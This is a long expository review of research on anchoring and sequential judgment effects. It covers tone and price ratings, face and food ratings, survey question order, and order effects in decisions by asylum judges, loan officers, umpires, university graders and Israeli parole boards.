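People see the anchor, but whether they notice its influence depends partly on which explanation is right. If Anna takes 3,000 miles as a hint or adjusts from it step by step, she could probably say so. If selective accessibility is right, the influence would be harder to notice, because the facts she recalls about the Mississippi are true and would seem like her own thoughts. Strack and Mussweiler gave this as a reason why people may fail to correct for the anchor's influence.

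People's own reports are a doubtful guide to why anchors work. In the letter-counting experiment, Röseler and colleagues asked participants how far they had followed the hints. Sixteen of the 60 answered "much" or "very strong", but their choices as a group showed no detectable pull toward the hints. People may have reported what seemed likely, as Nisbett and Wilson's argument would suggest. Reports of adjustment also need caution, because participants can list each step away from an anchor when asked, but the request itself may make them proceed in steps.

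#### Do warnings and incentives remove the pull?

In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), Epley and Gilovich argued that the effect of a warning depends on where the anchor came from. They reasoned that adjusting from a self-generated anchor takes effort, so people who try harder should adjust more. They thought anchors from an experimenter worked through biased recall, which extra effort would not correct. In one experiment with 48 people, a warning about anchoring increased adjustment from self-generated anchors.

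Larger studies have not confirmed this. Norris (2019) repeated the experiment with samples of 207, 195 and 197 people and found no consistent evidence that a warning increased adjustment from self-generated anchors. Röseler and colleagues ran three replications of Epley and Gilovich's work with 657 people. Warnings made no detectable difference to either kind of anchor, and neither did a second mental task or how much people generally enjoyed thinking. FORRT's entry on the 2006 paper also lists a 2021 replication by Kroworsch and colleagues, which found evidence against an effect of warnings.

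A warning may fail because it tells Ben only that his estimate may be too close to 200 miles. To correct the estimate, he would also need to know how far the anchor had moved it, which means knowing what he would have said without the anchor.

If Simmons and colleagues are right, incentives should reduce anchoring mainly when people know which way to adjust. The metastudy's weak results for incentives and for knowing the direction do not settle this, because their argument is about the two combined.

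Anchors should have no effect on people who already know the answer. Someone who believes the Mississippi is 2,350 miles long can use that figure both to say whether the river is longer or shorter than the anchor and to give its length, just as a woman asked whether she is older or younger than 40 can still report her true age. Strack and Mussweiler noted in 1997 that, curiously, nobody had tested this, probably because psychologists thought anchoring required uncertainty.

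## Does the last item change the rating of the next?

When people rate a series of things, each rating tends to lean toward the previous one. In experiments on prices and faces, when the previous answer was ten points higher, the next was roughly two points higher. The effect of the previous item itself, apart from the answer it received, is smaller and has been found in both directions.

Anchors seem to work only when people consider them as possible answers. In a series of ratings, the previous answer always meets that condition, because the person has just given it to the same question. But a series is harder to interpret than an anchoring experiment, where researchers assign the anchors at random. In a series, the person produces the previous answer, and whatever led them to it may still affect the next one.

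### Judging tones

Much of the early evidence comes from judgments of loudness. In *Sequential effects in absolute judgments of loudness* (1968), Holland and Lockhead played ten tones in random order to three graduate students, who made 2,700 judgments each. The students typed a number from 1 (quietest) to 10 (loudest) and then saw the correct number. The tones were hard to tell apart, and the students got only about a third of them right.

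Their errors depended on the previous tone. On average, they judged tones 5 and 6 correctly after another 5 or 6, but 0.8 too high after a 9 or 10 and 0.8 too low after a 1 or 2, a pattern called assimilation. One trial later the error reversed, which is called contrast. Across all tones, answers were 0.4 too high immediately after a 9 or 10 and 0.2 too low one trial later. Weaker contrast lasted for several more trials.

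The students repeated their last answer slightly more often than chance, but their whole scale of answers also shifted toward the previous tone. They most often called tone 5 a "4" after tone 1 and a "7" after tone 10. Their next answers averaged 5.49 after an answer that was two steps too high and 5.46 after an answer that was two steps too low, so they were not overcorrecting for mistakes.

Holland and Lockhead proposed that listeners compare each tone with their memory of the previous one, which shifts toward the tones before it. Listeners then remember a loud tone as quieter than it was, so the next tone seems louder by comparison. If the tones before the previous one were loud, listeners remember the previous tone as too loud, so the current tone seems too quiet. This memory error could therefore produce both assimilation to the last tone and contrast with earlier ones.

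In Lockhead and King's *A Memory Model of Sequential Effects in Scaling Tasks* (1983), two listeners typed how many times as loud each tone was as the one before, so the right answer for a repeated tone was 1. Their average answers for repeated tones ranged from 0.3 for one of the quietest to 2.35 for one of the louder ones. A repeated quiet tone seemed quieter the second time, as expected if the listener remembered its first appearance as louder than it was. Simple blending of successive sounds in the ear can't explain this, because it should make identical tones the most likely to sound the same.

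Lockhead and King proposed another possible cause of the contrast. Someone who hears tone 5 after tone 9 may call it a 6. When told the answer was 5, they conclude that their numbers are running high and lower the next few. Listeners might base this correction on a running average of recent tones, which would explain why the contrast lasts for several trials.

### The influence of the whole set

The other items in a set can also affect an item's rating, whatever their order. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson proposed *adaptation-level theory*, in which people judge each thing against a neutral point, so that anything above it seems large and anything below it seems small. The neutral point is a weighted average of what they have experienced, including the current series, the background and older memories. Helson used a geometric average, which multiplies the values and takes a root,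 because the senses respond more to ratios than to differences.

Suppose two groups of people rate how expensive five bottles of wine are. One group sees prices of £10, £20, £30, £40 and £100, and the other sees £10, £40, £80, £90 and £100. If only these prices matter, the neutral point, where a bottle seems neither cheap nor expensive, is the fifth root of their product. That is about £30 for the first group and £49 for the second, so the £40 bottle should seem expensive to the first group and cheap to the second.

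In 1965 Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory*, which replaces the average with two other properties of the set. One is how far along the range an item lies, and the other is its rank:

judgment = w × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

The rank counts from the lowest item, and w is the weight people give to the range, often about a half. The £40 bottle is a third of the way along the range in both sets. It ranks fourth of five in the first set, which gives 3/4, and second in the second set, which gives 1/4. With w at a half, the judgments are 0.54 and 0.29, or ratings of about 4.3 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Parducci, the rank matters because people like to use all the points on a scale about equally often.

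Helson's and Parducci's theories make different predictions when two sets of stimuli have the same average but different midpoints or medians. Parducci and his colleagues varied these separately in 1960 and found that judgments followed the midpoint and the median. The principle extends beyond simple stimuli. In another of Parducci's experiments, how serious a moral offence seemed depended on the other offences in the list, even when he told people to ignore them.

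Parducci's formula gives the same answer whatever order the bottles come in, so it can't explain why tone 5 sounds louder after tone 9. Helson's can account for order if it gives recent items more weight, but it then predicts contrast with the previous item, whereas Holland and Lockhead's listeners showed assimilation.

### Separating the item from the response

Researchers now often analyse a series with a regression that Jesteadt, Luce and Green recommended in 1977:

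current response = constant + a × current item + b × previous item + c × previous response

Each item enters the model as a measured value, such as its loudness or price. For a photograph, this can be the average rating that other people gave it. A negative b means contrast with the previous item, and a positive c means assimilation toward the previous response.

Suppose someone scores photographs from 0 to 100, and the regression gives this equation:

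score = 20 + 0.5 × current photograph − 0.1 × previous photograph + 0.2 × previous score

A photograph that other people value at 50 would then get these scores:

| Value of the previous photograph | Score it received | Score for the current photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 60 | 52 |
| 70 | 50 | 48 |
| 70 | 60 | 50 |

The second row shows assimilation toward the previous score, and the third shows contrast with the previous photograph. The two effects cancel in the last row, which is the usual case. This person's scores rise by half a point for each point of value, so a photograph worth 70 normally gets 60. A researcher who looked only at the previous photograph's value would therefore find no effect.

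The table could come from someone whose judgments are influenced by both the previous photograph and its score, or from someone who is not influenced by the previous photograph at all but whose generosity comes and goes. If the second person gives 60 to a photograph they would normally give 50, they are probably in a generous spell. If a fifth of the extra generosity remains on the next trial, the next photograph gets two extra points. If they give 50 to a photograph they would normally give 60, they are probably in a strict spell, and the next photograph loses two points. These are the numbers in the table, so the regression cannot distinguish the two explanations.

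### Prices

Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, used this regression to test whether the pattern found with tones also holds for ordinary objects. They asked 25 staff and students to estimate the prices of 100 Ikea chairs from photographs, in a different random order for each person. The coefficient was 0.163 for the previous estimate and −0.034 for the previous chair's actual price. Because the regression used logarithms of the prices, an estimate tended to be 12% higher when the previous estimate was twice as high. It tended to be about 2% lower when the previous chair's actual price was twice as high and the previous estimate was the same.

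A second experiment, in which 28 students priced women's shoes, gave similar results. Estimates were £1.62 higher for each £10 increase in the student's previous estimate, and 49p lower for each £10 increase in the previous shoe's actual price. The previous trial explained less than 4% of the variation in estimates, while the current shoe's actual price explained about 42%.

Matthews and Stewart found no sign that people's estimates had drifted steadily over the session. This rules out a constant upward or downward trend but not a standard that moves up and down. In their more informative third experiment, another 28 students did the same task but saw the real price after each estimate. The effect of the previous estimate fell to a nonsignificant 0.046, and the effect of the previous shoe's real price changed from contrast to assimilation, at 0.058.

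The pull toward the previous shoe's real price is easier to explain if people use the last item as a point of reference and, when they know its true price, rely on that instead of their own guess. Feedback might have removed the first effect just by keeping people's standards from drifting, but drifting standards would not pull estimates toward the real price. Feedback also reduced the typical error from about £30 to £22. Courts, banks and schools can rarely use this remedy, because nobody can reveal the right answer after each case.

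### Faces

Faces have no true attractiveness score, so *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models* (Kramer and Jones, 2020) used the average rating that 41 people gave each of 100 women's faces on a scale from 0 to 9. Then 188 students rated the same faces in five experiments. When the regression included both the previous face's average and the student's rating of it, the rating had a coefficient of 0.16 to 0.26 and the average had one of −0.04 to −0.17, the familiar mixture of assimilation and contrast. When the regression included the average without the student's rating, the contrast disappeared in two experiments and became significant assimilation in the other three.

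Kramer and Jones blamed *multicollinearity*, which arises when two predictors in a regression are closely related. Attractive faces mostly get high ratings (the correlation here was about 0.58), so there are few trials that come after an attractive face with a low rating or a plain face with a high one. They concluded that the regression with both predictors is uninterpretable.

That is probably too harsh. Correlated predictors make each estimate less precise but, as Matthews and Stewart note, do not bias it. The sign changes mainly because the two analyses measure different things. The regression with both predictors compares faces that received the same rating, while the regression with only the face also includes the influence that passes through the rating. In the fourth experiment, a face one point more attractive got a rating 1.02 points higher, so the total effect should be −0.14 +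 0.26 × 1.02, or about 0.13, compared with the 0.11 that Kramer and Jones found.

Omitting a predictor can therefore hide an effect by letting contrast and assimilation cancel, but including one can also create an effect, because among faces that received the same rating, the more attractive ones were rated when the rater was being strict. If only the raters' changing standards were involved, the previous face on its own should make no difference. Its coefficients were 0.03 and 0.05 in the two experiments where it had left the screen, which could easily be chance, and 0.07, 0.11 and 0.11 in the three where people could still see it. So a face that remains visible probably draws the next rating toward it, although a direct comparison of the first two experiments found no reliable difference.

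Kramer and Jones also tested whether people were saving effort by clicking near their last click. In the fifth experiment, they arranged the scale in a circle around the face and returned the cursor to the centre before each trial. Assimilation toward the previous rating was as strong as before.

#### Removing the item or the response

A more direct solution is to change the experiment so that only one influence is possible. In one of the two tasks in *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments* (Kramer and Pustelnik, 2021), 62 volunteers looked at a face for three seconds without rating it, then rated another. Each extra point of attractiveness in the first face lowered the second face's rating by 0.14. The volunteers hadn't rated the first face, so neither a correlated rating nor a spell of generous rating can explain this contrast.

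In the other task, people clicked on a number they were told to select and then rated a face. A number one point higher raised the rating by 0.02, which narrowly missed significance, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect by about four to one. But an instructed number, like an incidental anchor, is not a judgment. The experiment suggests that using one end of a scale has little effect on the next answer, though deciding that a face deserves an 8 may still affect it.

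Other experiments with the same aim have given the opposite result. In a 2017 study by Chang and colleagues, people viewed one artistic photograph without rating it and liked the next one more if the first was attractive. In 2016 Xia and colleagues had people rate a set of faces twice in different orders, and used the ratings from one run to measure the faces in the other, so that a passing mood in one run could not distort both measures. They also found assimilation. Brief exposures seem to favour assimilation and long ones contrast, but Chang and colleagues also showed their photographs for three seconds, so exposure time cannot fully explain the difference.

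### Food and paintings

Judgments of food have given more consistent results, in much larger samples. Alais, Burr and Carlson (2024), in *Positive serial dependence in ratings of food images for appeal and calories*, showed 150 images in random order, three times each, for a quarter of a second at a time. One group of 330 people rated calories and another of 359 rated appeal. Both groups' ratings leaned toward the previous image. The effect peaked at about one point on a scale where the average image scored around 50, and it faded when successive images were very different.

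As a check, Alais and colleagues repeated the analysis with the next image in place of the previous one. People had not seen that image yet, so any apparent influence had to come from the analysis. This influence was 0.13 points for calories and 0.19 for appeal, far below the effect of the previous image. People whose ratings of the same image varied more also showed more assimilation, perhaps because people rely more on what they have just seen when they are less sure of their judgment.

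Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential dependency for affective appraisal of food images*, asked 1,278 people in 16 countries to rate how pleasant and how emotionally arousing they found 60 images of food. Both kinds of rating shifted toward the rating of the previous image. Pleasantness ratings also shifted away from the ratings of earlier images, up to four back, much as with the tones. But because they sorted trials by each person's own previous rating, periods when a person rated generously could explain part of the shift toward the previous rating, though not the shift away from earlier ones.

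Paintings give a similar result. In *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments* (Kim, Burr and Alais, 2019), each participant rated 40 landscapes and still lifes 20 times each. People rated a painting higher after an attractive painting than after a less attractive one, whether they saw each for a second or a quarter of a second. The effect was again largest when the two paintings were fairly close in attractiveness.

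### Is it in what people see or what they decide?

Vision researchers call assimilation to recent stimuli or responses *serial dependence*. Modern work on it grew quickly after 2014, when Jason Fischer and David Whitney reported that people see a tilted pattern as closer to the previous pattern than it really is. They suggested that the brain blends the present with the recent past because this is usually useful. Objects rarely change from one second to the next, so blending would smooth out blinks, shadows and other noise, but in an experiment with randomly ordered pictures it only adds error.

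Others think that people see the patterns correctly but blend each decision with earlier ones. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the previous stimulus or the previous response better predicts the error, but the two are normally almost the same. Gallagher and Benton (2024) separated them in *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*. Seventeen people saw a tilted pattern and rotated a pair of dots to match it. When someone's error was between 10 and 30 degrees, the next pattern appeared halfway between the true tilt and the tilt they had reported. Their next answers were biased toward the reported tilt by 2.4 degrees.

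This could favour an explanation based on decisions, but Gallagher and Benton point out that a report may also be the best available measure of what the person saw. Someone who saw the pattern as more tilted would report it that way, and that perception could then affect the next one. A run of errors in the same direction would also produce the result without any influence from the previous trial.

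Brain recordings can show the two stages separately. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reactivation of previous decisions repulsively biases sensory encoding but attractively biases decision-making*, asked 29 people to remember where a red dot had appeared and then move a cursor to that place. Traces of the previous report reappeared in their brain activity at both stages. The activity pattern shifted away from the previous report while people looked at the new dot, and toward the previous report while they chose their answer. Only the later shift was related to how strongly each person's answers showed the bias. The correlation was modest (0.37) and only just significant. The bias itself was tiny. Moving the previous report by a centimetre moved the next one by about 0.04 millimetres.

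Still, opposite influences at two stages would explain much of the confusing evidence. *Laws of concatenated perception* (2019) concludes from experiments on tilt that contrast dominates after a stimulus that requires no decision, and that assimilation arises when people make successive decisions. Kramer and Pustelnik's result with an unrated face fits this pattern, but Chang's result with unrated photographs doesn't. Studies of other senses and tasks, including *Opposing serial effects of stimulus and choice in speech perception* (2024) and *Exploring the role of serial dependence in visual time perception* (2025), also report attraction to the previous response and repulsion from the previous stimulus.

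The most recent evidence also leans toward an effect on decisions rather than perception. *Serial dependence is a decision-level process, not a perceptual one* (Demczuk, Clarke and Yousif, 2026) tested judgments of how many items there were and how much coins were worth. The previous item's effect was much stronger when people produced an estimate than when they chose between two options, and for coin value it appeared only in the estimates. Distorted vision should affect both tasks, and people do not literally see a coin's value.

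Defenders of a perceptual effect can point to a 2017 experiment in which people reported the mirror image of every second pattern, and their answers still leaned toward the previous pattern. They cannot simply have been repeating a movement, although they may have made the biased decision first and flipped it afterwards. *Serial dependence in time perception requires consistent motor responses* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for judgments of duration, so movement may matter in some tasks. In *Quantifying effects of inattention on serial dependence in numerosity and orientation judgments* (2026), even the direction of the effect depended on the task, the quality of the evidence and how much attention people could spare. Each experiment had only 10 to 12 people, so this is weak evidence about any particular condition.

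The decision account seems to fit ratings of prices, food or paintings better, because how expensive a chair looks depends on knowledge and comparison at least as much as on vision.

#### How far back does the influence reach?

Fischer and Whitney also reported that patterns from more than one trial back affected the current answer. Esposito, Fornaciai and Gori (2026), in *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence*, warn that such effects can be illusory. If each response shifts toward the previous one, it also shifts indirectly toward the one before that. They simulated people influenced only by their previous response, and the usual test found a false effect from two trials back in up to 65% of the simulated experiments. Removing the effect of the previous response before testing reduced this rate to 8% or less.

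Applying this correction to data from one of Fischer and Whitney's original experiments reduced the effect of the trial two back from 0.90 degrees to 0.42, which was no longer significant. That experiment had only four participants, so a real effect remains possible. An inherited lean produces assimilation, so this problem does not undermine the contrast found with tones.

### Question order in surveys

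Each question in a survey can change how people understand the next. In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked American students how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the general question came first (a correlation of −0.12) but closely related when the dating question did (0.66). The explanation was accessibility, the idea behind much priming research. Students who had just thought about dating apparently used it to judge their lives in general.

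Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai found something similar in 1991 with questions about marriage and life as a whole. The correlation between the answers rose from 0.32 to 0.67 when the marriage question came first, but fell to 0.18 when the researchers introduced the two questions together. They argued that people follow the conversational rule against repeating themselves, so someone who has just described their marriage may take "life as a whole" to mean life apart from the marriage. On this account, an earlier question can add information to the next answer or remove it.

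The evidence for this plausible idea was thin. With about 50 people in each group, the rise in correlation from 0.32 to 0.67 is only 2.3 standard errors. The second Many Labs project repeated the comparison with roughly 7,000 people and found a slightly lower correlation when the specific question came first, the opposite of the original result. In 2005 Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi had pooled the earlier experiments and found that order made little difference on average. One likely reason is that most people think about their marriage when they judge their lives, whether or not someone has just mentioned it.

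Other order effects have held up much better. In 1948 American interviewers asked whether the United States should let in reporters from communist countries. About 36% of people agreed when this question came first, and 73% agreed when it came after a question about whether communist countries should let in American reporters. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55% and 75%. The first Many Labs project found the effect again with an updated version about North Korea. Besides bringing an idea to mind, the earlier question makes people notice that they would be denying others what they demand for themselves.

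Rating one person can also move the rating of the next toward the first or away from it. In a 1997 Gallup poll that David Moore later described, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and 68% called Al Gore honest when each man's name came first. When each came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so their ratings moved closer together. The ratings of the Republicans Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole moved further apart when each came second.

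The effects can be large even for questions about a person's own life. In its daily surveys, Gallup asked a random half of respondents about politics just before asking them to evaluate their lives. The economist Angus Deaton reported in 2012 that this lowered the average evaluation by almost as much as losing a job does. When Gallup added a question about people's personal lives between the two, most of the difference disappeared.

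## Do professionals' decisions depend on the order of cases?

Professionals' decisions depend on the order of cases, but the most carefully measured effects are small. American asylum judges are slightly less likely to grant a claim just after granting one, and university graders give slightly lower marks as they work through a pile. In the most famous study, Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, but order probably explains only part of this fall.

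### What records of real decisions can show

In the experiments on prices and faces, the researchers shuffled the items. In a court or a bank, the order of cases may be related to their merits, for example if a war leads to many strong asylum claims at once. Researchers studying these decisions therefore need cases in a nearly random order, or must show that patterns in the order could not have produced their result.

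If cases come in random order, one decision should not predict the next, so researchers can detect an influence by checking whether it does. To tell which decisions were mistakes, they also need a measure of each case's quality that does not come from the person deciding it.

A gradual drift in standards can look like assimilation, as it can in the laboratory. Pooling lenient and strict judges can have the same effect, because lenient judges produce long runs of approvals. Comparing each decision with the judge's average creates the opposite error, making decisions seem to alternate. If a judge grants exactly one of two claims, for example, the two decisions must differ, whatever the reasons for them. The average therefore needs to leave out the decision under study.

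### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, used records from three kinds of professionals to test whether people are less likely to say "yes" just after saying "yes". They controlled for each person's general leniency where it varied a lot.

The first dataset covered 150,357 decisions by 357 American asylum judges between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and the judges generally heard them in order of arrival. Because the strength of claims might have changed over time, Chen and colleagues also controlled for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum. They could not tell whether any given decision was correct.

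The loan data came from an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in which Indian loan officers with an average of ten years of banking experience judged real past applications. Each session had six files in random order, and the researchers knew which loans had performed well. They also randomly assigned the officers to pay schemes. Under the "flat" scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for every approval, good or bad. The other schemes rewarded accuracy, and the strictest deducted 100 rupees for approving a bad loan.

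The third group was 127 baseball umpires. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls the pitch a "strike" if it passed through a zone defined in the rules, and otherwise a "ball". Cameras recorded the location of about 1.5 million such pitches to within a square centimetre. Pitchers don't choose locations at random, but the researchers could test whether an umpire called pitches in the same place differently depending on the previous call.

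All three groups tended to alternate. To show what this means for individual cases, Chen and colleagues estimated the share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the effect:

share reversed = 2 × b × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the overall rate of "yes" decisions, and b is how much lower the chance of a "yes" is after a "yes" than after a "no". Suppose a judge grants half of all claims and b is 3.3 percentage points. The chance of a grant is then 48.35% after a grant and 51.65% after a denial. Both are 1.65 points from 50%, so about 1.65% of decisions change.

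| Decision-makers | Fall in the chance of "yes" after a "yes" (percentage points) | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges, all cases | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Asylum judges with grant rates of 20–80%, similar cases on the same day | 3.3 | 1.6% |
| Loan officers on flat pay | 8 | 2.6% |
| Loan officers on flat pay with approval rates of 30–70% | 23 | 9% |
| Umpires, all called pitches | 0.9 | 0.4% |
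| Umpires, consecutive called pitches | 1.5 | 0.6% |

The reversal figures for umpires and for all asylum judges come from applying the formula to their overall rates of "yes" decisions, 30% for umpires and 29% for asylum judges. "Similar cases" are pairs in which both applicants came forward themselves or the government started both cases.

The largest figures apply only to particular groups. Judges who deny nearly every claim can rarely alternate between granting and denying, and some loan officers on flat pay may have approved almost everything. Still, a 1.6% rate of wrong outcomes is high for asylum cases, where a denial can send someone back to imprisonment or torture.

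Alternation was stronger when consecutive cases were similar. Among asylum judges, it was about three times as strong when the two applicants had the same nationality. It was weaker among judges with more than eight years' experience, and it weakened as individual judges gained experience. It was also weaker among loan officers who were older, had postgraduate degrees or spent longer on the file. Paying loan officers for accuracy largely removed it, although those with moderate approval rates were still 5 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one. The pay result is stronger evidence than the comparisons of age and education because the researchers assigned the pay schemes at random.

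One flaw in the loan experiment is that most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. A bad loan was therefore a little more likely after a good one, so an accurate officer would alternate slightly. But the officers were not very accurate, approving 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones, so this would explain only about half a percentage point of the 8-point effect. Controlling for the true quality of each loan also made little difference.

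### Why would a professional alternate?

Chen and colleagues favour the *gambler's fallacy* as the explanation. This is the belief that streaks are less likely in a random sequence than they really are. After a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, many people expect tails. Similarly, a judge who has just granted asylum may expect the next claim to be weak, and this may sway the decision if the evidence is unclear.

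This explains why alternation was ten to fifteen times stronger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones. It could also explain the effect of experience, since experienced judges may believe in streaks as much as others do but rely more on the evidence in front of them.

A judge with a private quota would also grant fewer claims after a run of grants. But under a quota, the order of past decisions shouldn't matter, only the number of grants. After two denials, judges were 5.5 percentage points more likely to grant asylum than after two grants, and 3.7 points more likely than after a denial followed by a grant. After a grant followed by a denial, they were about as likely to grant asylum as after two denials. The two mixed sequences each contain one grant, so a simple quota can't explain why judges responded differently to them. Umpires' decisions also depended on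 the most recent call, but loan officers' did not, perhaps because there was too little data.

It also seems unlikely that the professionals were still learning where to set their standard, since most had years of experience and the rules of baseball fix the standard for umpires. Umpires don't seem to have been making up for harsh calls with kind ones, because they alternated more after correct calls than after mistakes. A desire to look balanced to other people can't easily explain the loan results, because the banks saw only the officers' overall accuracy, not the order of their decisions.

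#### Contrast remains possible

The researchers could not exclude contrast as an explanation, because it differs from the gambler's fallacy mainly in timing, and records of decisions do not show when the bias began. After a strong case, someone who commits the fallacy expects the next case to be weak before seeing it, while contrast arises from comparing the two cases afterwards.

The researchers tested for contrast by including the previous decision and the previous case's quality in one regression, much as studies of price and face ratings do. Under contrast, an especially strong previous case should reduce the chance of a "yes" even when the previous decision was the same. For judges and loan officers, the previous case's quality had no reliable effect. But the measures of quality were imperfect, and the decision itself may have been a better guide to how strong the case had seemed. Umpires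 were slightly more likely to make the opposite call next after an obvious strike, which fits contrast.

Contrast is a more natural explanation for the result of a 2014 study by Bhargava and Fisman. As Chen and colleagues describe it, speed daters were more likely to reject a candidate if the previous one had been very attractive. The daters were not professionals, but they were making real choices. Vives and colleagues reported in 2021 that candidates in a hiring process were less likely to pass if they came after someone who had received a generous rating. Contrast could explain this too, or the evaluators could have been trying to make up for their earlier generosity.

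These results differ from the laboratory ratings, where the previous answer mostly pulls the next one toward it. Perhaps people find a run of five approvals suspicious but not a run of middling ratings. The direction of the effect may also depend on the raters. Zhao and colleagues point out that most of the early essay experiments that found contrast used inexperienced, untrained people who gave only a few ratings.

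Although yes-or-no decisions sometimes alternate, one refusal can also make another more likely. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which people decided whether to grant two applications, one involving multiple sclerosis and the other depression. People generally accepted the multiple sclerosis application when they saw it on its own, but tended to refuse it after considering the depression application, which most people refused in either order. Having refused one application, they may have felt they had to refuse the other to be consistent.

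### Grades and surnames

Griffiths's letter to *Times Higher Education* suggested that students late in the alphabet lose out when markers work through an alphabetical pile. Pei, Wang and Li tested this in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, using records from the University of Michigan between 2014 and 2022. Canvas, a system through which students submit work and staff grade it, showed graders the submissions in order of surname by default. Students whose surnames began with A were eighth in that order on average, and those with Z were fortieth.

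Graders gave lower scores to assignments they marked later. The second ten assignments scored 0.05 standard deviations lower than the first ten, and the gap grew steadily to 0.21 for the sixth ten. The comparison adjusted for differences between graders and for students' grades in other courses, among other things.

The effect of surnames was much smaller. Compared with grading in a roughly random order, alphabetical grading raised the scores of students with names from A to E by 0.016 standard deviations and lowered those from U to Z by 0.017. The article's text gives figures of about 0.16 and 0.15, but the smaller ones, from its regression table, are much more plausible. Students late in the alphabet are not always graded last, and many classes are small. Weighting the effect of each grading position by how often each group's work was marked there gives a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations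 between the two groups, close to the 0.033 in the table.

*Keeping up with the Joneses?* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024) put the gap at 0.6 points out of 100. That is usually too little to notice on one assignment, but the disadvantage falls on the same students repeatedly, and the researchers found that it also affected course grades. The gap was clearer in the humanities and social sciences than in engineering or medicine, perhaps because essays leave more to the grader's judgment.

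About 5% of graders worked from Z to A, and for them the gap reversed, with students late in the alphabet gaining and those early in it losing. This is good evidence that the cause is place in the queue rather than something about students with particular surnames or graders' attitudes to their names. But this was not a randomized experiment, because these graders chose to work backwards and may have differed in other ways.

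The larger estimate of 0.21 is less secure than the surname gap because graders who departed from the default order may have saved difficult or poor work until last. Pei and colleagues tried to reduce one such problem by removing the latest 10% of submissions, which lowered the estimate to 0.18.

#### What causes the drift?

The drift is a position effect with several possible causes. Graders may get tired and impatient. KQED's *How the First Letter of Your Last Name Can Affect Your Grades* describes two other possibilities, that graders who have given many high marks may become stricter to avoid seeming too generous, or that they may start out too generous and become more accurate. Simonsohn and Gino (2013) reported a related pattern in MBA admissions interviews, where interviewers seemed to treat each day's applicants as a separate group and react to the scores they had already given that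 day.

Pei and colleagues thought their evidence pointed to fatigue. Assignments graded later received more negative and less polite comments, even when the scores were the same. Students whose work was graded later also asked for regrades more often, which suggests that the grading got worse.

However, the researchers defined each assignment's place in the regrade data by the last time its grade changed, so an assignment whose mark changed after a complaint would move to the end of the queue. Complaints could therefore make an assignment look late even if being graded late had not caused the complaint. The smaller differences by surname avoid most of this problem, since a complaint doesn't change a student's name. With alphabetical grading, students with surnames from A to E were less likely to ask for a regrade and those from P to T slightly more likely, but the increase for U to Z was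 not significant.

Nobody asked the graders whether they had noticed their marks drifting. Wang suggested the drift may have been unconscious, but at least one instructor seems to have been aware of the risk and asked Canvas for a random order in 2018, writing that "bias starts to creep in with fatigue".

*Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* cites earlier evidence that contestants who perform first or last receive better evaluations. Fatigue alone would not explain an advantage for those who perform last.

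### The Israeli parole boards

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, each sitting with a criminologist and a social worker. Most were on parole requests, and the rest were on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after a break.

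They proposed *mental depletion* as the explanation, the idea that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource. A depleted judge would choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. In support, they found that favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and had longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). They could not say whether food, rest or a better mood restored the judges, because every break included a meal.

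Judges who had ruled favourably more often that day were more likely to grant the next request, the opposite of what would be expected if they were using up a daily quota of favourable rulings. The order of cases did not closely follow the seriousness of the crime or the prisoner's record.

#### Were the cases in random order?

The order of cases depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. Danziger and colleagues argued that lawyers could not exploit this, because they waited in a separate room and did not know when the judge had taken a break. Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges at Cornell University, still suspected that the judges had ordered the cases without the researchers realising it. Levav answered in Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011) that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

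Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and came to a different conclusion. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. They also learned that judges might try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer. But Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

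#### Can time management produce the decline?

Glöckner also points out that the fall is very large, equivalent to an effect size of 1.96. Pooled laboratory studies of depletion suggest an effect between −0.10 and 0.25, and a replication in 23 laboratories found 0.04. Real hearings may be more tiring than laboratory tasks, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

He simulated a judge who made no errors and received cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. Favourable rulings took longer, as in the real data. The judge worked for up to an hour and did not start a case that would run past the hour. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would fit but only 12% of the favourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favourable, although the judge's standards had not changed.

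Cases that did not fit into one session went first in the next, which raised the share of favourable rulings there. The simulated share started at about 45% and fell steeply.

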